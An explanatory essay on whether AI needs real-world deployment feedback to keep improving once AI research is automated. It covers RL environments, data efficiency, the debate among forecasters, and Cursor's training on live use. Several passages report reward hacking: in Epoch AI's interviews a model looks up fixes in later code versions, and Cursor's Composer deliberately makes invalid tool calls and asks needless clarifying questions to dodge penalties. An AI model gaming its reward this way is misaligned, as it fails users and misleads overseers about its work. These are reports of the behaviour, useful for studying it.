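# Whether AI needs feedback from real-world use to keep improving once AI research is automated

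## What does it mean for an AI model to learn from deployment?

Deployment feedback is information from an AI model's real-world use that developers apply to improve that model or a later one. It can be the outcome of a task, a user's correction, an unforeseen failure, or an unexpected kind of request. How much AI progress depends on this feedback became a subject of dispute in 2025 and 2026. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve themselves inside a data centre until, within months or a few years, they outperform people at almost everything. Sceptics reply that a model gets good at what it can practise, and that most of the material for practice is in offices, hospitals, factories and markets. If the sceptics are right, AI can improve only as fast as those places adopt it.

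### How developers make a model, and why it then stops learning

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in two main stages.

During pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. The network tends to learn whatever helps with prediction, which turned out to include facts, grammar, programming languages and some ability to reason.

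Reinforcement learning comes second. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. A simulated task together with its check is called a reinforcement learning environment. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an overview for general readers, compares it to a video game in which the model wins points and which it can replay far more often than anyone could repeat a task in the world. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies whose environments teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, developers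 increasingly look for gains in the stage after initial training.

A model's weights, the numbers inside it, normally stay the same after its release, however many people use it. The model adapts within a conversation because it computes each reply from everything in the conversation so far. This adaptation, called in-context learning, ends when the conversation does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

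Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The first few suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote them and told the model they were bad. By the next session, the improvement was gone. Written summaries did not reliably prevent this loss. Claude Code, a programming assistant, summarises a long session so that it can continue, but Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

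### Three routes from use to improvement

Feedback can still reach a model or its successor by three routes, but people who argue about deployment are often thinking of only one.

The first is the log, a record of what users asked, what the model did at each step and, where developers can find out, what happened afterwards. Developers use this record as training data. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described two ways of doing so in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, using AI research as the example. When a model finds a training method that works, the company can rebuild that experiment as an environment for later models to attempt, or train directly on the record of the successful run. Either way, the outcome is the valuable part, because without it developers learn what people want but rather little about whether the answer was any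 good.

Use also exposes failures and new kinds of task, and developers can learn from these without training on customers' data. Once they know where the model falls short, they make practice material for that gap. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two examples of faults that testing missed. Both took real use to find, but neither took millions of records to describe. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help for early warning. The early Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected people to continue past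 a handful of turns.

Much of the current trade in training environments also involves finding a failure and building practice around it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), drawing on an account by the environment builder Mechanize, describes each environment as a week of one engineer's work on a single failure in a leading model. Such a failure may turn up in a company's own testing as easily as in customers' use, so patching failures does not by itself show that deployment supplies them.

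On the third route, called continual learning, the model itself changes as it works and keeps what it has learned. Patel compares today's models, which can't do this, to saxophone students who each get one attempt and then write down what went wrong for the next student, who has never held the instrument either. In August 2026 he used the comparison again, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, to explain why he does not expect AIs to do whole jobs as well as people if they can only leave themselves notes between sessions. If the problem were solved, copies of a model could pool their experience, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly with no further progress in algorithms, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In 2025 he gave a 50% chance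 that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, also considered the gap serious, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

The first route requires a company to have permission to train on what its customers do. The second requires only that the company hear about the failure. The third requires a method that hasn't been invented yet, and the model would then have to be deployed to do the jobs.

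Revenue from deployment does not count as deployment feedback. It speeds up AI progress by paying for more chips, but it carries no information about tasks, and a company that raised the same sum from investors could buy the same chips.

### What automated research might lead to

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a measure of it in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A company reaches what he calls AI-human parity when it would make about as much research progress with its AIs and no human researchers as with its human researchers and no AI from after 2020. Laboratories have automated part of this work with coding agents that now write and edit whole files, as Anthropic's *When AI builds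 itself* describes.

Automating AI research may lead to a software intelligence explosion. AI systems would improve algorithms and training methods, the better systems would make the next improvements sooner, and progress would accelerate while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. The general idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, and *RSI Is the New AGI* describes his 1965 argument about self-improving machines as the best-known early statement of it. Greenblatt's median guess is that this loop would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year.

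A domain-general superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, not only at AI research. Reed's examples of what it would have to do are curing Alzheimer's disease, designing mosquito-sized killer drones and managing a Fortune 500 company. Patel asks whether it could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. Most of the disagreement over deployment feedback is about whether a software intelligence explosion would produce such a system, because an AI could be better than anyone at making neural networks more efficient and still not know how to run a chip factory.

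### How the argument took shape

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay was about AI's effects on the economy. They compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave better data, which made better cars. AlphaZero's loop took hours, while the cars' took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. They added that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so such loops may have to run separately in each sector or even each firm. Narayanan wrote on a slide for the World Bank, "Now AI needs to learn by doing." He and Kapoor hold that their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. A later restatement in AI as Normal Technology extends it to self-improving AI, arguing that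 benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system, not when they develop it.

Patel's June 2025 essay shifted the question to capability. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI should be able to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress otherwise stalled, because data on those tasks are easy to collect. Patel disagreed. He guessed that AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment in that case, because a model that cannot build up context on the job cannot work as an employee, however much data it was trained on.

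Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, gave the sceptical case its most explicit form in May 2026. His target is the inference that domain-general superintelligence would arrive soon after the automation of AI research. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
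3. Better sample efficiency, meaning the ability to reach a given level of skill from less data, cannot close the gap, because for most tasks the relevant data do not exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data (training data that an AI system produces) cannot close it either, because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand, and because some of the data arise only when people with unknown preferences act in a market.
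5. In most fields other than coding, therefore, the data for superintelligence will become available only as AI spreads through the economy.

The title of Reed's essay comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would raise its scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure. He allows that a laboratory could rebuild parts of the economy for itself instead of relying on ordinary deployment, hiring workers and running factories, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

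In August 2026 Patel put a similar worry to Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Companies had spent billions collecting the judgement of human experts, and Patel could not see how automated researchers would replace it. Greenblatt thought the spending on experts mattered less than better knowledge of which environments to build. He also expected training across a very wide range of environments to give an AI a general skill of getting up to speed, which it could use to learn a job at the chip maker TSMC. Patel concluded that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that the speedup was plausible. He called it an empirical question how far skill at checkable tasks would carry over to persuading a president or running Google.

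Davidson's reply to the sceptics, published on 8 September 2026, starts from a classification that he credits to Herbie Bradley, whom Reed also names as a source of his own view. Developers can be short of data in three ways. They may need more of a kind they already have, such as text like Wikipedia's (quantity). Their data may show the right skill at too low a standard, in which case they need better examples, such as step-by-step expert solutions to difficult mathematics problems (quality). Or their data may not show the skill at all (coverage). For example, a company may hold plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anybody built one. Reed's second and third steps are claims about coverage. Gains in sample efficiency don't impress him because they help a learner that has a little data, and he thinks that for most tasks there is none.

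Forethought's essay then divides the future into three phases, and a shortage that matters in one need not matter in another.

| Phase | What happens | Where Davidson sees a possible shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Progress continues much as it has until AIs match people at AI research | Quantity and quality already hold back pretraining; coverage too, if skills from one environment carry over poorly to others |
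| Software intelligence explosion | Skill at AI research rises very fast inside a data centre, while distant skills may lag | Quality, once it has to exceed what top experts can show; coverage, because no human has written about techniques that AIs have just invented |
| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs | Coverage, which he expects companies to supply quickly in competitive industries |

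He concludes that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

### Three meanings of "needed"

Reed and Davidson can seem to disagree more than they do, because the claim that AI "needs" deployment feedback may mean at least three things, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

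None of these writers holds the strongest version of the claim, that models stop improving altogether without feedback from deployment. AlphaZero got better at chess with no outside data, and Reed himself treats coding as an exception, partly because AI companies use their own models to write code.

Reed's own claim is that an AI might keep improving at AI research but remain poor at most other work until people put it to that work. This is the version of the claim that bears directly on domain-general superintelligence, and most of Patel's doubts are of this kind. Greenblatt disputes both the claim and its importance. He argues that an AI that excelled at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world while remaining bad at politics. The world could therefore change very quickly even if Reed is right.

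Feedback may instead only speed up learning, so that models would acquire the same skills without it, but later. Davidson's view is close to this for the explosion itself, although he thinks AI will use real-world data afterwards to learn particular jobs, and he guesses that in competitive industries it would learn to do most of the work within a year. Even a delay could change the character of the growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot run towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If developers had to wait for results from customers before building each new generation of models, the generation time could never fall below that wait.

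## How much practice data does a model need to learn a new skill?

How long developers would have to wait for results from the outside world depends partly on how much practice a model needs to become good at a skill. Models need far more practice than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that data explains most of the recent progress in AI. Companies have given their models more and better data, and have spent ever more computing power on producing it. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years.

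He counts reinforcement learning as part of this because it uses computing power to find good attempts, which the model then learns to predict much as it earlier learned to predict web pages.

### A model and a child

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a millionfold, though its size depends heavily on which end of that range one uses.

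| What the person takes in by adulthood | Model trains on 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million words | 50,000 times as much | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 billion tokens, counting all the senses | 100 times as much | 1,000 | 2,000 |

So a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens, while ten trillion gives 50,000. (Tokens are a little shorter than words, and correcting for this would lower the first row by roughly a quarter.)

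The second row reflects an objection that Patel himself addresses. Children also see, touch and hear things other than speech, and he accepts that this could bring their intake to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. That shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but not that the senses contribute nothing, since a blind person still hears and touches.

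Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining before the child was born. Amodei holds a version of this view, placing pretraining somewhere between evolution and individual learning because a model starts from random weights while a baby's brain already has its regions wired up. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the rules for learning than the things learned. He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill after pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. This last point matters most for deployment feedback, because its main use would be to teach an already trained model another job.

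The headline ratio also doesn't account for breadth. A model learns dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming from its trillions of tokens, and no child learns all that from 200 million words. Comparisons of single skills are fairer, and they show a smaller but still large gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't yet produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

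### What a bigger model would save

Larger models learn more from the same data, so one might hope that size will close the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts today's frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights). To show why he thinks size can't be enough, he uses a formula from the 2022 paper in which DeepMind introduced its Chinchilla model:

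L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error that training tries to reduce, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove. A, B, α and β are constants, and DeepMind's researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Adding parameters shrinks the second term but does not change the third, which depends on the amount of training data.

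Patel starts from a model that makes the best use of its computing power. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so at a fixed cost a developer who raises N by 1% must cut D by about 1%. At the best split, the benefit of the first change just cancels the harm of the second, which means that

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old size before the model is as inaccurate as it was at the start. Because the data term varies as 1/D^0.28, the developer can cut D by a factor of

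1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. A model that needs 50,000 times as much data as a person would still need nearly 6,000 times as much if it were infinitely large.

The saving in data depends on the starting point. Suppose a company wanted a model that was cheap to run, so it used a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the data. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would then let it cut its data about 200-fold, which is much more than Patel's factor but still well below 50,000.

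All of this describes one training recipe, in which a network learns to predict text. Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". He is probably right that size alone won't put models on the human curve. But a new way of learning would have its own curve, and the Chinchilla formula can't predict where it would lie. Prediction error also isn't the same as skill. A bigger model might need almost as much text as a smaller one to reach a given error, yet learn a new task afterwards from far fewer examples.

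### How companies make practice data

A common reinforcement learning method compares many attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards what the better attempts did. If every attempt fails, there are no better attempts to learn from, so someone must first get the model to succeed sometimes. Patel says this is why companies buy so many demonstrations from human experts. He cites job advertisements at Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit such experts, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and create rubrics for grading attempts.

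Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them for the research institute Epoch AI. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. Interviewees also worried about reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the repair in a later version of the same code.

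Most of the work of building a practice task goes into the grader. Mechanize tells recruits that a task takes about a week, and that coming up with the idea and a first grader is the easy part. Its graders combine ordinary software tests with a rubric that another AI system applies. In one of its examples of a bad task, the model had to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed the work there, and it scored zero because the grader checked only the original. The method is similar outside software. For a legal environment, a builder explained in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, lawyers from large firms write up a real project and list the messages, emails and files that belong to it. AI models then help to fill them in.

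Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and very occasionally $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. AI companies also build tasks in-house, and a company such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, can use its users' data to do so. Patel estimates the expert-data industry's total revenue at billions of dollars a year.

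These prices look less strange beside the cost of using a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a company spends $2,400 of computing power on each task, assuming that it uses the task five times. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, which would cover 100 to 1,000 attempts at between ten cents and a dollar each. Either way, a poor task wastes the computing power that the company spends on it. (Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in the higher figure.)

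At $200 to $2,000 each, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. If every task took an engineer a week, building 500,000 would take about 10,000 working years, so production on this scale needs AI to do much of the work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's blog post, reaches the same conclusion because hand-written test sets contain only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few to train on. Mechanize already has its engineers direct coding agents and write little code themselves, although it also expects tasks to become complex enough to need whole teams.

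Patel thinks that companies can afford to be this inefficient about common tasks. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model's training pays off over billions of sessions. The economics are much worse for rare tasks. In December 2025 Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said that she spent time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel argued that nobody would build a separate training pipeline for each small job in each laboratory, such as reading slides prepared in that laboratory's particular way, whereas a new employee just learns these jobs.

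### Is expert data what drives progress?

Reed also thinks models now do more with each unit of computing power mostly because their data have improved, and less because their algorithms have, citing Anson Ho and Beren Millidge. In his Forethought essay, Davidson finds it plausible that better data account for a large part of those gains.

Greenblatt replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people use "data" for two different things. FineWeb is a newer collection of web text than OpenWebText, and he attributes the improvement between them to a better understanding of which pages to keep. Researchers can study that question with chips and without human experts, so he would call the improvement an algorithmic advance. If he is right, automated researchers could keep making such improvements inside the data centre, and evidence that "data" drove past progress would do little to support the sceptics'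 case.

He thinks it wouldn't have made a huge difference if companies had gone without the last two doublings of data from paid experts. Companies now use AI systems heavily to build training environments, and he bets that a random sample of the environments behind Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, would look very different from the work people give it. He imagines Mythos building two training pipelines, one with today's methods, internet data and very few experts, and the other with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first would do quite well, though he notes that Mythos might not be able to train a model better than itself.

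Patel thought the market had already settled the question, since Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, cited a Business Insider report of talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, Mechanize would keep its technology and Google would get a non-exclusive licence and some of the staff, so Google would be paying partly for people. 凤凰网 also lists Patel among Mechanize's investors.

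Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel said that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt agreed, but said that a high price for Mechanize then couldn't show that data were the main driver either. He seems right, but the same objection applies to his own comparison, because the share of its budget a company spends on experts doesn't show what it would lose without them.

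Patel said in the same interview that he and Jerry Han, a college student, were running an experiment that should separate the effect of pretraining data from that of pretraining methods. They were training models with the best current recipe on the best datasets of each year from 2019 to 2026, and with each year's recipe on the 2026 data. But newer datasets owe much of their quality to better filtering, so even a large effect of data wouldn't settle the argument with Greenblatt about experts.

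### What fast followers show

Patel also points to how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can train on the answers a leading model gives to the public, which researchers call distillation, but it can't get the leader's training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those tricks were what mattered, so data must be the real driver of progress.

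The inference is weaker than it looks, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good. If a leading model improved at mathematics through a better algorithm, its answers would improve too, and a model trained on them would get much of the benefit without the algorithm. Fast copying shows that skill can be passed on through data, but not how the leading model acquired it.

Companies can also catch up in other ways. Six months earlier Patel himself had suggested that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering might explain why no company kept a lead for long, and all of these spread methods as well as data. Microsoft AI (2026) says it developed MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, on the principle that a model should learn its abilities and not inherit them through distillation. It says the model is competitive with others of similar size on science, mathematics and programming.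 This shows that a company can build a respectable model without copying another model's answers, but not that it can reach the frontier this way, and Microsoft concedes that distillation is faster.

### Does practice at one task help with others?

The amount of data companies need also depends on transfer, meaning how far training on some tasks improves a model at tasks it hasn't trained on. If transfer is strong, building environments for a modest range of work could be enough for a model to learn much of the rest, but if it is weak, a company would need practice material for nearly every job.

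Amodei expects strong transfer, by analogy with early pretraining. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of text, fan fiction as he remembered it. Models of that period didn't generalize well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of pages linked on Reddit, and it could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to programming to many other tasks. On this view, companies build environments to make training broader, and don't need one for every skill.

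The comparison is imperfect because the text for GPT-2 already existed and cost almost nothing to gather, while somebody has to build each environment, and GPT-2's history doesn't show how many kinds of environment would be enough. Amodei also said that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time across a wide variety of tasks, so each equal gain requires multiplying training time by the same factor. Patel has cited an estimate by Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that a boost comparable to one GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

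Amodei said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with a checkable result to tasks without one. He gave no measurements in that exchange, and he had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Greenblatt says that models have improved at everything, and he finds it hard to name a domain where Mythos isn't far better than GPT-4, even among those where work is difficult to check. He also says that a model can now learn its way around an unfamiliar codebase in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, while models from a year or two earlier matched perhaps a day of human effort. It still doesn't match someone who has worked on the code for two years.

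It's hard to attribute all of this to transfer. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, companies also used more computing power, improved their pretraining text and paid experts in many of these fields. Any of these changes could have made a model better at essays or legal advice even without practice at programming.

Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion, but he writes that generalization from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. If that continues, he thinks companies might have to create data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which may be one reason demand for them was shrinking. Patel also takes the companies' spending as a sign of limited generalization, since a firm that expected its models to learn on the job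 soon wouldn't need to train them on PowerPoint. But a company that sells an office assistant would want it to be good at PowerPoint from the first day, whatever its researchers believed about transfer.

Reed adds that if reinforcement learning generalized well, companies would have shown it by now. This argument is weak because companies keep most of their training results secret.

The interviews do contain evidence that practice carries over to harder problems of a similar kind. Environment builders prefer tasks that share underlying skills, and they mix difficulties because a model can learn a task it always failed at first after training on easier ones. Neither Patel nor Greenblatt had a result showing whether practice also carries over from debugging to running a company.

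### Why models are so uneven

Researchers call the abilities of current models "jagged" because a model can be superb at one thing and poor at something that seems easier. Reed gives the example of a system that outscores Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law, and that loses at tic-tac-toe. He attributes this unevenness to what the models have practised. He argues that if AI had a single general intelligence that rose over time, its abilities should have risen together more than they have.

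Reed attributes the pattern to what people have put on the internet. Public repositories contain the code that programmers write, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of anyone carrying out the steps. Reed thinks this is why Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion and still not play it very well. He compares the situation to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, even with today's talent and chips. He thinks most kinds of work are in that position now.

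Greenblatt agrees that AI abilities are uneven but describes the unevenness differently. He expects AIs to be extraordinary wherever feedback is quick, as in writing the low-level code that runs on chips, and merely good elsewhere. On his account, AIs do best where their work is easy to check. This is difficult to separate from Reed's explanation, because companies give models the most practice on those same tasks. The two explanations would predict different results on a task that is easy to check but that nobody has trained a model on, or on one with plentiful records but no clear measure of success.

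Tic-tac-toe is a poor example for Reed's wider argument because a programmer could write a perfect simulator for it in an afternoon. A model's failure at the game shows that models don't get good at what they haven't practised, but not that the practice would be hard to supply. His argument depends on tasks where it is hard to supply, such as raising a startup's second large round of investment, known as a Series B. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, and there is no simple simulator for it either.

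## What has training on real use added so far?

A computer can run and test code, so a company can train a programming model without asking any user what they thought of it. Programming is nevertheless the field with the best public evidence on what users' reactions can teach a model. Most of it comes from Cursor, the code editor company, which has published accounts of how it trains on its users' behaviour. (The editor has since become Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

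### Learning which suggestions to hold back

Cursor first tried training on real use with Tab, its autocomplete model. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of what people accept and reject.

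To learn from that record, the company needs a reward. Jain gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by showing nothing when it estimates a lower chance. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

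The training program then follows a rule called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J the average reward, s the state of the user's code, a the model's action, π the probability that the model takes that action, and R the reward. The rule raises the probability of actions that earned reward and lowers the probability of actions that lost reward. It only works on actions that the current model took. Once the weights change, the old records come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new records. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

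The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had dropped 21% of its suggestions, and users would have rejected all of those, its accept rate would have risen by 27%. No filter is that accurate, so the remaining suggestions probably improved a little too. But most of the gain seems to come from better choices about when to make a suggestion, which was what Cursor had set out to improve.

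### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is a more ambitious model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for it:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, across billions of tokens of real sessions.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
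3. The training program works out how to adjust all the model's weights, and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' reactions to it start the next round.

The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, speed matters because the data should come from the model in training or one very close to it. The signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions. Cursor trains on real use because the person giving the instructions is the hardest part of a coding task to simulate, much harder than the computer.

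Cursor then tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

Cursor measured these figures on its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the test. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error, the starting rates or how long the training lasted. The length of training matters a lot, because a 2% gain would be impressive after a weekend but not after several months.

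It's also unclear how much of this improvement comes from greater capability. A shorter wait doesn't mean that the model can solve harder problems. Edits survive more often if the model writes better code, but also if it picks up a team's habits, avoids changes nobody asked for, or attempts fewer difficult things. Users may complain less because the tone has improved. Publishing the model's scores on difficult, fixed tasks before and after the training would help separate these explanations, but Cursor used its benchmark to catch regressions and did not report a gain on it. The figures are good evidence that training on real use can fit an already competent model more closely to its users, but they are weak evidence that it teaches the model to solve harder problems.

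A sceptic such as Reed could fairly answer that fitting what users want is part of ability. Knowing what a customer meant by a vague request is a large part of many jobs, and that knowledge comes from customers. Cursor hopes to take this further by training versions for particular organisations.

The five-hour cycle may get longer as agents become more capable. Users now react within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Feedback would then arrive less often, though it should be clearer because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right settings but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

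### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without helping users. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

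In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. So it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

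Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk with real users than in simulation but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. In both cases the reward failed to capture this. Users' annoyance at broken calls couldn't correct the model while Cursor's software was discarding those examples, and Cursor noticed the needless questions because it was monitoring the model's behaviour as well as its reward.

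### What Composer learned before it met users

Cassano said Cursor can use this method only to improve a model, not to create one from scratch. People have to be using the model before it can learn from them, and they won't use a bad one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, called the method the cherry on top.

The two men also gave practical reasons why Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation. There, a company can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which gives a much more precise signal than the single attempt a real user sees. Bad attempts in simulation waste some computing power but don't annoy customers. Training on live use also leaves expensive chips idle for long periods.

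The results of that earlier stage look much larger. Cursor's research team started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), they first continued its pretraining on a mixture made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. In Cursor's own test set-up the models scored as follows (percentages):

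| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

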